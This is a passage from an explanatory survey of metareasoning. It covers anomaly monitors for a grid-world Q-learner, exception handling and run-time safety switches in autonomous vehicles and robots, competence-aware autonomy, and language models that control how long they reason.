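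The system uses the same clock to check the loop itself. If the loop makes no progress on a problem for long enough, the system treats the delay as a new anomaly and can abandon the problem, postpone it or ask for help. This is a practical way to limit how long the system spends on a repair, though it doesn't find the best amount of time to spend.

### A Q-learner on a grid

*The metacognitive loop I* tests the method on an agent that learns by Q-learning. The agent keeps a table with a value for each action $a$ in each state $s$, which estimates the reward it can expect if it takes that action and then acts well. After every action, it updates the table:

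$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big(r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)\Big)$$

Here $r$ is the reward the agent has just received, $s'$ is the state it has reached, and the maximum is the value of the best action $b$ in that state. The learning rate $\alpha$, which was 0.5, sets how far the old value moves towards the new evidence. The discount $\gamma$, which was 0.9, makes later rewards worth less than immediate ones. The agent usually takes the action with the highest value, and this set of choices is its policy. With a probability $\varepsilon$ of 0.05, it takes a random action instead, to keep exploring.

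Suppose the table gives a value of 10 to a move that earns a reward of 10, and the reward suddenly becomes −10. Ignoring any later rewards, the value falls to 0 after one visit and −5 after two. But the squares further away still have their old high values, which lead the agent towards the corner it should now avoid. The drop in value spreads back to those squares only as the agent moves through them again.

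A reward that changes from negative to positive is even harder to learn about, because the agent has learned to stay away from it. When the agent is next to the reward, it has to make a random move in the right one of four directions to reach it, which has a probability of 0.05 × 1/4, or 1.25%. It rarely gets that close, since its policy leads it elsewhere.

The grid had 8 by 8 squares, with a reward in each of two opposite corners. After collecting a reward, the agent restarted at a random square that had none. It took 10,000 steps with one pair of rewards, such as 25 and 5, which was enough to learn a very good policy. The researchers then switched to another pair without warning and let it take 10,000 more. They tried 22 kinds of change, ran each 20 times and averaged the results. They measured performance as the agent's reward per step divided by the theoretical maximum, so a perfect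 agent would score 1.

They scored the size of each change with the formula

$$D = \frac{T}{16} + 3V^+ + V^-$$

where $T$ is the number of squares in which the agent should now head for the other corner, $V^+$ counts negative rewards that became positive, and $V^-$ counts positive rewards that became negative. Changing the rewards from 10 and −10 to −10 and 10 affects all 64 squares and reverses both signs, so it scores 4 + 3 + 1 = 8. Changing them from 19 and 21 to 21 and 19 scores 0, because the agent should still head for the same corner from every square.

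Q-learning is guaranteed to eventually find the best policy if the world stays the same, and a nearly optimal one if the world changes slowly. But after these sudden changes, the plain learner did worse the larger the change was, with a correlation of −0.85. The researchers built the formula from features they expected to cause trouble for a Q-learner, so the correlation supports their explanation but doesn't establish a general law about large changes.

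### Starting again after three surprises

The simplest monitor discarded the whole policy if the agent did not receive the expected reward three times in a row. The agent then learned the new grid from scratch, so its performance depended much less on what had changed. The larger the change, the better this agent did relative to the plain learner (correlation 0.79).

The learner with the monitor did slightly worse than the plain learner on small changes. When the rewards changed from 19 and 21 to 21 and 19, the old policy was still good, but the monitor discarded it. The plain learner only had to adjust a few values.

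The monitor was also slow to detect changes of sign. The agent avoided a corner that had become negative after one or two visits, and it already avoided the corner that had become positive, so the monitor could take a long time to collect the three surprises it needed.

A more sensitive monitor counted any of three events as an anomaly:

- The agent received an unexpected reward.
- The agent went three times as long as expected without a reward.
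- The average reward per step fell to 85% of the expected level.

The sensitive monitor still discarded the policy after three anomalies. It reacted faster to large changes, but it also reacted to minor problems that had nothing to do with the experiment. In some runs, the agent went through three or four policies. The time between rewards depends partly on where the agent restarts and on its random moves, so some of these alarms were presumably due to chance. The faster detection and the overreactions almost cancelled out, and the sensitive monitor averaged 0.546 over all the changes, compared with 0.545 for the simple one.

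### Matching the response to the problem

The researchers next replaced relearning with a milder response. After three anomalies, the agent kept its policy but explored more for 2,000 steps. In one version, the probability of a random move stayed at 0.8 throughout, while in another it fell steadily from 0.8 back to 0.05.

The last monitor chose between relearning and exploring. It gave each anomaly a score, as follows:

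| Anomaly | Score |
|---|---|
| Three times the expected wait for a reward | 2 |
| Average reward below 80% of the expected level | 2 |
| Negative reward became positive | 4 |
| Positive reward became negative, and the agent had expected an above-average reward | 4 |
| Positive reward became negative, and the agent had not expected an above-average reward | 2 |
| Above-average reward fell by more than a quarter but stayed positive | 3 |
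| Any other unexpected reward | 1 |

After three anomalies, the monitor added up their scores. If the total was above 7, the agent discarded its policy and started again. Otherwise, it raised its exploration probability by a tenth of the total and let it fall back over 2,000 steps. For example, if the reward in a corner drops from 25 to 5, three visits bring the total to 9 and the agent starts again. If the reward drops only from 21 to 19, three visits bring the total to 3, so the agent keeps its policy and raises its exploration probability from 0.05 to 0.35.

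Two further rules prevented overreactions. When the monitor detected a long wait or a low average, it ignored both kinds of anomaly for the next 50 steps. After each response, it waited 2,000 steps before responding again, to give the response time to work.

These are the average scores across all the changes:

| Agent | All steps after the change | Last 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learner | 0.530 | 0.60 |
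| Simple monitor, relearns | 0.545 | not reported |
| Sensitive monitor, relearns | 0.546 | 0.64 |
| Sensitive monitor, explores at a steady rate | 0.510 | 0.70 |
| Sensitive monitor, explores at a falling rate | 0.526 | 0.66 |
| Graded monitor | 0.567 | not reported |

The graded monitor had the best overall average, about 7% above plain Q-learning. Steady exploration had the worst average but the best performance in the final 2,000 steps. Over all 10,000 steps, it averaged 0.02 less reward per step than plain Q-learning. By the end it was earning 0.10 more per step, so it would have made up the loss in about 2,000 further steps if that lead had lasted. The best response therefore depends on how long the world will stay as it is, which the agent doesn't know.

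The results for medium-sized changes are less clear. *The metacognitive loop I* describes the graded monitor as equal to or better than plain Q-learning in every case. Anderson and Perlis, and Haidarian and colleagues, describe the same series of experiments but mention some worse results on medium-sized changes. On large changes, the graded monitor could also do worse than the sensitive one. An agent that avoids a corner has little information about how that corner has changed, so the monitor may underestimate the problem and make the agent explore when it should relearn.

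The researchers also tried two other learning methods, SARSA and prioritized sweeping. Both performed much like Q-learning after a change, so the researchers inferred in the 2006 paper that both would benefit from the monitors as much as Q-learning did.

### When monitoring is worth the false alarms

A monitor can fail to detect a change, raise a false alarm or choose the wrong response. The researchers' test for whether it improves performance compares the gains from true detections with the losses from false alarms:

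$$D \times V > F \times I$$

Here $D$ is the number of true detections in some period (not the size of a change, as above), and $V$ is the average value of responding to one. $F$ is the number of false alarms, and $I$ is the average loss from an unnecessary response. Suppose a monitor detects 2 real changes, and each response gains 300 units of reward. Each false alarm loses 100. With 5 false alarms, the agent gains 600 and loses 500, a net gain of 100. With 10, it loses 1,000, so the monitor leaves it 400 worse off.

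Equivalently, with these values, the monitor is worth using if more than a quarter of its alarms are real. The share is 2 out of 7 (29%) in the first case and 2 out of 12 (17%) in the second.

Whether a monitor meets this condition depends on the environment as well as on the monitor. Suppose a monitor detects every real change but also raises a false alarm every 1,000 steps on average. If the world changes every 2,500 steps, the monitor raises 2.5 false alarms per real change and does more good than harm. If the world changes every 5,000 steps, it raises 5 false alarms per real change and does more harm than good.

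A designer can improve the balance by making the detector more accurate or by choosing responses that lose less when they are unnecessary. If an unnecessary response loses only 50, the monitor with 10 false alarms again gains more than it loses, as long as the milder response still gains 300 when the change is real. A milder response often gains less than that, because an agent that needs a new policy may benefit little from exploring a bit more. The graded monitor is meant to avoid this problem by saving relearning for anomalies that look serious.

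The comparison so far leaves out the monitor's computation. Suppose a unit of performance is worth $1 and a unit of computing costs $0.10. A plain system that achieves 1 unit of performance with 1 unit of computing has a net value of $0.90. A monitored system that achieves 2 units of performance with 10 units of computing has a net value of $1. The monitored system achieves much less performance per unit of computing, but its net value is slightly higher. In the grid experiments, the extra computation hardly mattered because the monitors needed almost none.

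The value of a response is the difference between how the agent performed and how it would have performed without the response. This difference is easier to measure in simulation, where a researcher can run the same change with and without the monitor. A deployed agent observes only one of the two outcomes, so it can't directly measure the benefit of its own interventions.

### Limits of the grid experiments

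The researchers defend the grid by arguing that the problem is harder to find in a simple world. If a learner has trouble recovering with 64 squares and four actions, they expect it to have more trouble in a complicated world. This is a reasonable argument that plain learners need help, but it doesn't show that the monitors would help in a complicated world. In *The Role of Metacognition in Robust AI Systems*, Schmill, Oates and colleagues accept that the grid offers so few choices that a designer could have anticipated all of the metacognition and built it into the learner.

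The rewards were also perfectly regular until the researchers changed them, so an unexpected reward reliably indicated a change. The same rule could fail where rewards vary by chance. If a corner normally gives its reward on 90% of visits, the chance of three misses in a row is 1 in 1,000. If it gives its reward on half of visits, the chance is 1 in 8, and the simple monitor would keep discarding a good policy. The researchers suggest replacing each expected value with a model of how the reward varies. The agent would then have to learn that model and recognise when it was out of date.

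The designers set all the thresholds by hand and tested successive monitors on the same 22 kinds of change. They designed the later monitors to correct weaknesses that these tests revealed, so the final scores may overstate how well the monitors would handle other changes. For example, long waits and low averages score 2 each, so three of them total only 6 and cannot exceed the threshold of 7, however bad they are. If a wall blocked the agent's usual route, and longer waits and a lower average were the only signs, the monitor would never trigger relearning. Because the monitor pauses after each response, it would also be slow to react to a second change that came 1,000 steps after it responded to the first.

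The changes were also sudden. An agent that keeps updating its expectations could miss a slow decline, because its expectations would adjust to each small loss before the next one came. An adversary who knew the thresholds could exploit this by keeping every change just below them, or could cause three minor surprises at a time to make the simple monitor relearn repeatedly. The experiments tested neither possibility.

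Another weakness of monitoring performance is that the agent can miss improvements in its world. Suppose the agent collects 10 from one corner and avoids the other, where the reward is −10. If the reward in the avoided corner rises to 100, the agent still performs as expected, so the monitor detects nothing. The agent can discover the improvement only by exploring. Anderson's team acknowledge this limitation. For cases where something else triggers the monitor, they suggest directed exploration, in which the agent favours actions it has seldom tried or visits particular squares regardless of its policy.

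This limits one advantage they claim for the loop. They argue that ordinary learners have to keep exploring in case the world changes, while an agent with a monitor can follow its best policy until something goes wrong. An agent that stopped exploring wouldn't lose reward to random moves, but it would never find the 100. Such an agent makes sense where random actions are dangerous or continuous learning could gradually spoil a skill. Monitoring is especially important in those cases because a system with a fixed policy won't recover by itself.

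### One monitor for many systems

In the grid experiments, the designers built each monitor into its learner. They later developed a separate module that they could attach to many kinds of system, which they call hosts. The host supplies its expectations, its observations and a list of the corrections it can make. The module contains three linked networks of concepts, one each for signs of trouble, types of failure and responses.

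*Ontologies for Reasoning about Failures in AI Systems*, by Schmill, Josyula and colleagues, gives the example of a Q-learner that moves into a square where it expects a reward. It also expects its horizontal position to change by one and its vertical position to stay the same. It reaches the square but gets no reward. The metareasoning module classifies this as a missing reward, which could mean that a sensor has failed or that the learner's model of the world is wrong. Since the position sensors behaved as expected and Q-learning depends on predicted rewards, an outdated model is a likely cause. The module then suggests corrections, such as resetting the learner's Q-values or raising its learning rate. If the first correction fails, the module lowers its confidence in that correction, adds any new evidence and tries another.

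An earlier version mapped signs directly to responses. The designers added the network of failures because one sign can have several causes, and some causes become plausible only when several signs appear together.

The module also has to decide which response to try first. *The Role of Metacognition in Robust AI Systems* gives a rule that calculates a response's expected cost as its cost multiplied by the probability that it fails. Suppose resetting the Q-values costs 100 and has a 90% chance of working, while raising exploration costs 20 and has a 40% chance. The expected costs are 10 and 12, so a module that starts with the lowest would reset first. But the learner incurs a response's full cost whether or not it works. If the chances are independent and the learner tries the second response only when the first fails, resetting first costs 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 102 on average, while exploring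 first costs 20 + 0.6 × 100 = 80. Cox and Perlis, in *Self-adjusting autonomous systems*, describe a version that instead picks the response with the highest expected utility, which can take the full cost into account.

Deciding when a response has failed is also hard. A repair may need time to work, depend on feedback from the host or succeed only some of the time. In the grid, the graded monitor simply waited 2,000 steps. Schmill and colleagues call this decision an open research problem for the general module. Stopping too soon may abandon a repair that was about to work, but the host keeps losing performance if the module waits too long.

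In one of the researchers' examples of recovery, a program plays Bolo, a tank game. The program had a plan for capturing gun posts by driving over them, which worked until it met posts that were armed and armoured. These destroyed its tank, which violated its main expectation. The program compared its successes with its failures and found that only posts with intact armour had destroyed it. It had no information about which action would damage the armour, so it ranked its actions by how likely they seemed to help and tried them until shooting worked. It then added shooting to its plan.

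The module can use some of the same concepts for Bolo and the train program. A destroyed tank and a contradiction in the program's beliefs about what a user wants both count as unexpected changes of state and point to an error in a model. The corrections differ because the tank needs a new plan, while the train program has to reconsider which train the user meant. This supports the idea that some knowledge about failure applies across tasks, but the designers still have to describe each host's expectations and possible corrections.

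Bolo gives the player a new tank whenever it loses one, so the program could learn from its destruction, an opportunity the robot at the gap would not have. Labiosa and Hanna's controller can act before a failure because it monitors uncertainty instead of waiting for bad results. It misses confident errors, but a performance monitor could detect those later.

By 2012, the Maryland researchers had attached prototypes of the general module to search-and-rescue robots, real and simulated Mars rovers, a simulated air traffic control system and a dialogue program. *Clashes in the Infosphere, General Intelligence, and Metacognition* (Perlis and Cox, 2012) describes a rescue robot that adjusts its speed, distance from obstacles and path-planning time when collisions increase. The paper reports that metacognitive loops improved every type of system the researchers tried, but it gives no figures for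 the improvements. This is much weaker evidence than the grid experiments provide, especially for the claim that the same module works well in different systems.

A general module may also have too little information about its host. *A Broad Vision for Intelligent Behavior* (Perlis, Cox and colleagues, 2013) describes experiments then under way to compare two versions of the loop in the dialogue program. One was the general module, which received only the information the program explicitly shared with it. The other was a specialised loop that ran inside the program's reasoning system and had access to all the information in the program. The specialised loop has more information for diagnosing a problem, but a designer can't simply attach it to a different system.

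## Robots that hand control to recovery and safety procedures

The Bolo program could lose a tank before it found a way to deal with armoured gun posts, but a self-driving car has to handle most obstacles correctly the first time. Its designers therefore prepare procedures for them in advance. The car's controller then has to identify the problem and select the procedure that should take over.

Svegliato, Wray and colleagues (2019), in *Belief Space Metareasoning for Exception Recovery*, built such a controller. They call a situation an exception if it violates the assumptions of the car's normal decision process. That process plans a route over a map of intersections and road segments, and it assumes that there are no obstacles. For each of three kinds of obstacle, the car has a handler, a separate decision process that gets the car past it:

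- A static obstacle, such as a parked car, stays where it is. The handler passes it immediately.
- A dynamic obstacle, such as a garbage truck, repeatedly stops and starts. The handler passes it with caution.
- An erratic obstacle, such as an animal, moves unpredictably. The handler stops and waits for it to move.

A fourth procedure gives control to the human driver. It covers any exception that has no handler of its own, and it carries a high penalty so that the controller doesn't use it for everything.

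The controller runs one process at a time. The normal process runs for a fixed period, while a handler runs until it finishes. Each process then returns a signal, for example that the car has completed the route or that an obstacle is still blocking the lane. The controller uses these signals to select the next process.

### Choosing a handler under uncertainty

The controller can't observe directly which exception has occurred. Svegliato and colleagues therefore use a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent has only indirect evidence about the state it is in. The agent keeps a belief $b$, which gives a probability for each state. After it takes action $a$ and observes $o$, the new probability of state $s'$ is

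$$b'(s') = \eta\, O(a,s',o) \sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\, b(s)$$

The sum predicts where the action leads, $O$ is the probability of the observation in the new state, and $\eta$ rescales the results so they add to 1. A policy assigns an action to every possible belief. Normal driving usually covers a large region of beliefs, and each handler covers a smaller one. The controller can also wait, edge forward or call the driver if the belief is too uncertain to pick a handler.

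Suppose a van has stopped in the car's lane. It is equally likely to be parked or about to move off, and the costs are as follows, with a high cost for the danger of a collision or a very long wait:

| Choice | Van is parked | Van is about to move |
|---|---|---|
| Pass immediately | 12 | 100 |
| Stop until the van moves | 100 | 13 |
| Call the driver | 31 | 31 |

If the controller has to choose now, it should call the driver, because each of the other choices carries an average penalty of about 56. But it can also wait briefly, for a penalty of 5. If the van is about to move, there is an 80% chance that it does so during the wait, and the controller then knows which handler to use. If the van stays still, the probability that it is parked rises from 50% to 83%, and passing it carries an average penalty of 26.7. Waiting once and then choosing has an expected total penalty of 26.2, which is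 better than calling the driver. Waiting a second time if the van hasn't moved lowers the expected total to 22.2. A third wait would raise it. If the penalty for each wait were 15 instead of 5, the controller should call the driver at once.

The controller represents each process by four profiles: the probable state of the car after the process has run, the exception likely to remain, the expected cost, and the signal the process is likely to return. Like the performance profiles of anytime algorithms, these let the controller ignore how a process works internally. But if a profile is inaccurate, the controller can make the wrong choice. In the van example, the stored cost of passing a van that is about to move is 100, so the controller passes after two waits. If the true cost is 400, it should wait a third time before passing.

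### The guarantee and the tests

Svegliato and colleagues call a handler strong if it resolves its exception from every state the car can be in, and conditionally strong if it always does so only from some states. Their definition of robustness requires that, for any exception in any state, at least one such handler is certain to resolve it. They prove that the car is robust, because a handler can always stop to avoid a collision and then continue once the obstacle no longer blocks the road.

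This argument is weakest for static obstacles, because a parked car may stay all day and waiting forever is a failure in the same model. The proof also covers only obstacles that the car has detected and identified, so it does not apply if the controller picks the wrong handler.

In simulation, the car drove a route with 12 obstacles, three of each kind and three that only the driver could handle. Without any handlers, all 12 would have caused a collision or an endless wait. None did so in the other versions:

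| Procedures available | Calls to the driver | Share of time driven autonomously | Route time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver only | 12 | 51.4% | 750.2 s |
| Driver and static handler | 9 | 60.3% | 700.0 s |
| Driver, static and dynamic handlers | 6 | 72.0% | 649.8 s |
| Driver and all three handlers | 3 | 84.3% | 599.5 s |

Each handler saved about 17 seconds per obstacle, mostly by avoiding the transfer of control, which took 8 seconds, apparently in each direction. The handlers were hardly faster than the driver. They took between 12.3 and 15.1 seconds, while the driver took 14.7 seconds on an unrecognised obstacle.

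The figures depend heavily on the route. If nothing but the driver could have handled any of the 12 obstacles, the full system would have done no better than the driver-only version. The comparison also doesn't include a version that has the same handlers but chooses between them more simply, such as by waiting five seconds and then passing anything that hasn't moved. It therefore shows that the handlers are useful, but not how much the controller's calculation of beliefs adds.

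Svegliato and colleagues also ran the complete system on a prototype car on a real road, where it dealt with a parked car, a slow-moving car and an unpredictable pedestrian. They describe this demonstration as effective but give no separate figures for it.

### Safety procedures that run alongside the task

An exception handler takes control only after the controller has recognised a problem. Some dangers need constant attention because it may be too late to respond once the robot has suspended its task. *Metareasoning for Safe Decision Making in Autonomous Systems* (Svegliato, Basich and colleagues, 2022) also treats safety as a metareasoning problem.

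Engineers often handle such dangers with run-time assurance. In its basic form, a switch monitors the main controller and gives control to a simpler backup before the system can reach an unsafe state. The aim is to use the main controller as much as safety allows. Engineers use this method in cars, aircraft, spacecraft and robot arms, partly because the main controllers have become too complicated to verify by traditional means.

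Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and its backup controller can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 40 metres to stop. If the switch that hands control to the backup checks the road every half second, the car can travel another 10 metres between checks, so the switch should start the backup when an obstacle is within 50 metres. This meta-level check only compares two distances, which takes almost no computation. But on a wet road that halves the braking, the car needs 80 metres to stop, so a switch set to 50 metres starts the backup too late.

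A robot with several safety procedures also needs a way to resolve conflicts between them. Imagine a warehouse robot with one process that makes deliveries and two that monitor dangers. One danger is slipping on a wet floor, and the other is a forklift approaching from behind. At each step, the two safety processes score every available action from 0 (no danger) to 3 (serious danger):

| Action | Danger of slipping | Danger from the forklift | Delay to the delivery |
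|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the same speed | 2 | 2 | none |
| Slow down | 0 | 3 | 10 s |
| Speed up | 3 | 0 | none |
| Turn into a side aisle | 1 | 1 | 30 s |

If each process recommended only its safest action, one would recommend slowing down and the other speeding up, and each would score the other's recommendation as the most dangerous action. A resolver that receives all the scores can choose the action whose worst score is lowest, which is turning into the side aisle, and use the delay to break ties.

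Another rule is to deal with the most urgent danger first. If the robot always gave priority to the forklift, it would speed up and risk a fall. Priority by urgency works better if later corrections can undo the side effects of earlier ones. In crowded airspace, for example, a safety system can first correct the pair of drones that most urgently needs it. The drones' normal planner can help by keeping three or more from meeting at once, since the corrections for several drones can conflict.

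Parallel processes let the robot consider two dangers in the same step, but each process still scores its own danger without accounting for the other. A forklift needs longer to stop on a wet floor. If the forklift process calculates its scores for a dry floor, its score of 1 for the side aisle may be too low, and the resolver has no information it could use to correct it.

### What separate models save and what they miss

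This weakness is worth accepting because a single model of everything quickly becomes too large. If a robot monitors five independent features of its surroundings, each with ten possible values, one joint model has 10⁵ = 100,000 states, while five separate models have 50 in total. A sixth such feature adds ten states to the separate models but multiplies the number of states in the joint model by ten.

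The count for Svegliato and colleagues' car is similar. Each handler's model has 40 states, which combine five positions relative to the obstacle with whether the left lane is open, whether the right lane is open, and whether the obstacle is blocking the road. On a map with 30 intersections, a joint model of navigation and three obstacles would have 30 × 40³ = 1,920,000 states. Svegliato and colleagues say that even the best solvers can't handle a partially observable problem of that size. Kept separate, the navigation model and the handlers have 150 states in total. The controller adds 16, one for each combination of four waiting times and four possible exceptions, counting "no obstacle" as one of the four.

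A designer can solve models this small before the car sets out, so the car only has to look up what to do. Budd and colleagues note that if a robot prepares all its plans beforehand, it no longer has to trade off planning against acting.

A robot that has to plan on the way must choose where to plan as well as when. Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2026), in *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments*, train an agent to make both choices. One of their examples is a robot in a radioactive area. Suppose the robot receives 5 units of radiation per second inside the area and none outside. It would receive 300 units if it stopped inside to plan for 60 seconds, but only 100 if it planned outside and the drive out and back took 20 seconds in total, so it should leave before it plans. Their agent did better than several alternatives on two families of test problems.

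Separate models can fail when hazards interact. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car. The controller's list allows for either no obstacle or exactly one of the three kinds, so its belief can't represent both. It may assign 50% to a static obstacle and 50% to an erratic one, as if it were unsure which of them was there. More observation may not settle the question, because each explanation accounts for only part of the scene. If the controller settles on the parked car, the static handler will pass immediately, even though the pedestrian is in the way. Svegliato and colleagues leave interacting exceptions to future work.

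A designer could list each combination as a separate exception. Three kinds of obstacle give 7 combinations, including each kind alone, but ten kinds give 1,023. A compromise is to model only pairs. Five features with ten values each form ten pairs with 100 states each, or 1,000 states in all. This is 1% of the size of the joint model, but it misses dangers that arise from three features together.

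Parts of the robot's own software can interact badly too. Molnar (2024) explains in *Metareasoning Strategies to Correct Navigation Failures of Autonomous Ground Robots* that path planners that work perfectly in theory sometimes fail when they run together with the programs that handle perception, mapping and the choice of goals. Testing the path planner alone wouldn't reveal these failures, which are a particular problem in complex places the robot hasn't explored. Molnar uses metareasoning to detect and overcome them in the Army Research Laboratory's software for ground robots.

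Hazards that nobody listed are even harder to handle. The safeguard is to call the driver, but this works only if the controller detects that none of its handlers fits, and the belief update can hide that mismatch. Suppose an observation has a probability of 0.001 if the obstacle is a parked car and 0.0001 if it is a garbage truck, and the two were equally likely beforehand. After rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1, the controller assigns 91% to the parked car, even though both explanations fit the observation badly.

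One remedy is to add an "unknown obstacle" to the list. If its initial probability is only 1%, but the observation has a probability of 0.05 when such an obstacle is present, then the probability of an unknown obstacle rises to about 48% after the observation, which could well be enough to justify calling the driver. Svegliato and colleagues' list of exceptions for the car has no such entry, and they don't explain how the car recognised the three unfamiliar obstacles on its test route.

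For some tasks, designers can't list every possible failure. A robot that opens a door or assembles furniture is in constant contact with objects, and small errors can lead to many different failures. *Efficient Recovery Learning using Model Predictive Meta-Reasoning* (2022) describes a method that first runs the robot's current strategy in simulation to discover how it fails. The method then concentrates on learning recoveries for the situations most relevant to the task, because learning one for every situation would take too much computation. Simulation can reveal failures that the designers overlooked, but only those that the simulator can reproduce.

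### Learning when to ask for help

Handovers took a lot of time in the car's tests, so a robot that calls for help whenever it is unsure may be safe but slow. Connor Basich and colleagues developed competence-aware systems, which learn from a person's feedback how much they can do alone.

Such a system works with several levels of autonomy, which might be acting alone, acting under supervision, and leaving the action to a person. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* defines the model by pairing every state and every action with a level. An autonomy profile $\kappa(s,a)$ specifies which levels are allowed for each state $s$ and action $a$, and the system looks for the policy with the lowest expected cost that uses only those levels. With three levels, a model with 40 states grows to 120. This is a small increase compared with adding another obstacle to a joint model, which would multiply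 its size by 40.

Suppose a car incurs a penalty of 15 for overtaking a stopped truck under supervision, plus 40 if the driver intervenes. Leaving the manoeuvre to the driver incurs a penalty of 31. Supervised overtaking then has the lower expected penalty if the driver intervenes in fewer than 40% of cases. By day, the driver has intervened in 2 of 20 attempts, so the expected penalty is 19 and the car should continue to overtake under supervision. At night, the driver has intervened in 8 of 10 attempts, so the expected penalty is 47 and the car should leave overtaking to the driver.

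Because the driver's feedback comes from outside the car's own model, it can correct an overconfident controller. But the car learns what its driver accepts, which may differ from what is safe. A driver who isn't paying attention will rarely intervene, and the car will then estimate that it needs little help.

*Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (2020) adds a rule called gated exploration, which lets the system try new levels of autonomy safely while a person is present. The paper proves that, under the usual conditions for convergence, the system eventually finds the best level for each situation, even if its initial estimates of the person's feedback are wrong. In experiments, it quickly reached the right level in almost all situations. Basich and colleagues planned to test the system with people and a real vehicle.

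They also mention using feedback to find features missing from the system's model. If the car in the example doesn't distinguish day from night, it records 10 interventions in 30 attempts. This 33% rate is below the threshold, so the car overtakes under supervision at all hours, which at night costs 47 instead of 31.

A robot can also be slow to learn that its abilities have changed. Suppose the car does distinguish day from night, and an update makes it drive well in the dark. If it weighs all its feedback equally, it needs 11 night-time attempts without an intervention before its estimate falls below 40%. It can't make those attempts while it leaves every such manoeuvre to the driver, so it has to explore, like the Q-learner that avoided a corner of its grid. Basich and colleagues list faster learning after such changes among the problems still to solve.

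## Language models that decide how long to think

A language model can spend longer on a mathematics problem without the problem changing, whereas a self-driving car has to deal with an obstacle while the traffic keeps moving. The model's decision about how long to think is therefore closer to that of a controller that stops an anytime algorithm.

Language models write their output one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working before it answers. In the working, it can split the problem into steps, check a result or try another method. Each token takes computation, called inference-time compute, so 8,000 tokens of working take about 16 times as much as 500.

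How long a language model thinks is a metareasoning decision, because further thinking can improve the answer but takes more computation. Like an anytime algorithm, the model should stop when no amount of further thinking would improve the answer enough to justify the extra computation.

Deciding when a language model should stop reasoning is harder than deciding when a route planner should stop searching. A planner can measure the length of its best route and keep that route while it looks for a better one. A language model usually can't measure whether its current answer is right, and if it keeps reasoning, it may replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

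There are four main ways to set the amount:

- **A fixed budget.** A developer or user sets the number of tokens before seeing how the reasoning goes. This needs no computation at run time, but easy and hard questions get the same amount.
- **A choice before answering.** The model, or a program in front of it, looks at the question and picks a short or a long mode. It can't take account of anything the reasoning later turns up.
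- **A stop during reasoning.** The model ends its own working, or a rule ends it when certain signs appear in the text.
- **A separate controller.** A second model or process reads the work so far and decides what happens next. It has the most information, but it uses computation of its own.

### What users of deployed models can set

Commercial developers combine these methods. According to OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models, a user can choose an effort level such as low, medium or high. The level influences how much the model reasons, but the model still determines how many tokens to use on each question. A user can also set a hard limit on output tokens, including those used for hidden reasoning. The guide warns that a model may reach this limit before it writes any visible answer, in which case the user still pays for the reasoning.

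According to Anthropic's documentation, users of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in 2025, could set a thinking budget of at least 1,024 tokens, which the model didn't have to use up. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, Anthropic added a mode in which the model decides whether and how much to think, while the user sets a general effort level. Google's documentation for Gemini 2.5 described a similar choice, in which users could either set a token budget or let the model decide. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a router in ChatGPT chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, based partly on the conversation's complexity and whether the user had asked for more thought.

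*Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes such commercial routing as a black box. Outsiders can't inspect how these products decide, so most of the detailed evidence comes from open models, many of them small.

### Rewarding reasoning for what it adds

*Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues, 2024) turns the value of computation into a reward for training. Let $x$ be a question, $y$ its correct answer and $z$ the model's working. The reward has the form

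$$R(x,y,z) = \log p(y \mid x,z) - \log p(y \mid x) - \gamma\, C(z)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, $C(z)$ grows with the length of the working, and $\gamma$ sets the price of length. The first two terms measure how much the working helped.

If the working raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the benefit is $\ln 4$, or 1.39. On an easier question, working of the same length may raise the probability from 0.90 to 0.95, a benefit of only 0.05. With a length penalty of 0.3, the reward is 1.09 in the first case and −0.25 in the second. The model writes several versions of its working for each training question, and the researchers train it on those with the highest rewards, then repeat the process.

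Across three models, this method produced 20–37% fewer tokens than two alternatives, with about the same performance. The first alternative showed the model a few worked examples. The second, STaR, trained the model on reasoning that led to correct answers, without penalizing length.

During training, the reward depends on knowing the correct answer, which the model's wrong beliefs can't distort. The model doesn't have the correct answer when it faces a new question, so it has to judge from experience with similar questions how much reasoning is needed. It may do too little on a question that looks easier than it is.

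### Choosing a mode before answering

In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters, small by current standards, to begin each response by naming one of three modes: NoThink for answering as quickly as possible, Short for brief reasoning and Long for extended reasoning. The same model chooses the mode and solves the problem, so the choice adds only the few tokens that name the mode.

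During training, a correct answer earned a reward that depended on the mode and on the number of tokens used:

| Tokens used | NoThink | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1.25 | 1.18 | 1.00 |
| 800 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 1.00 |
| 3,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8,192 | 0.35 | 0.73 | 1.00 |

A wrong answer received no reward. NoThink therefore gives the highest reward for a problem that the model can solve in fewer than about 800 tokens, and Short does from there to about 3,000. An answer also counted as wrong if it came after 1,024 tokens in NoThink or 3,000 in Short. Without these limits, the model could have named either mode and then reasoned at length.

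Such a model can easily end up using one mode for every problem. If a mode has a small advantage early in training, the model picks it more often, improves at it through more training, and stops using the others. Kassenaar and colleagues forced the model to use all three modes during the first half of training and added a small correction in favour of underused modes. By the end, it chose NoThink for about 20% of training attempts, Short for 32% and Long for 47%. It used Long more on harder problems, although it was never given the difficulty ratings.

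They trained it only on competition mathematics and tested it on three sets of mathematics problems. The results below are averages over three training runs:

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Mean tokens before | Mean tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 83.1% | 78.1% | 1,930 | 459 |
| MATH500 (competition problems) | 79.6% | 78.2% | 4,796 | 2,811 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (harder competition problems) | 24.8% | 24.9% | 12,266 | 10,716 |

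(The paper's results table puts the starting length on MATH500 slightly lower, at 4,743.)

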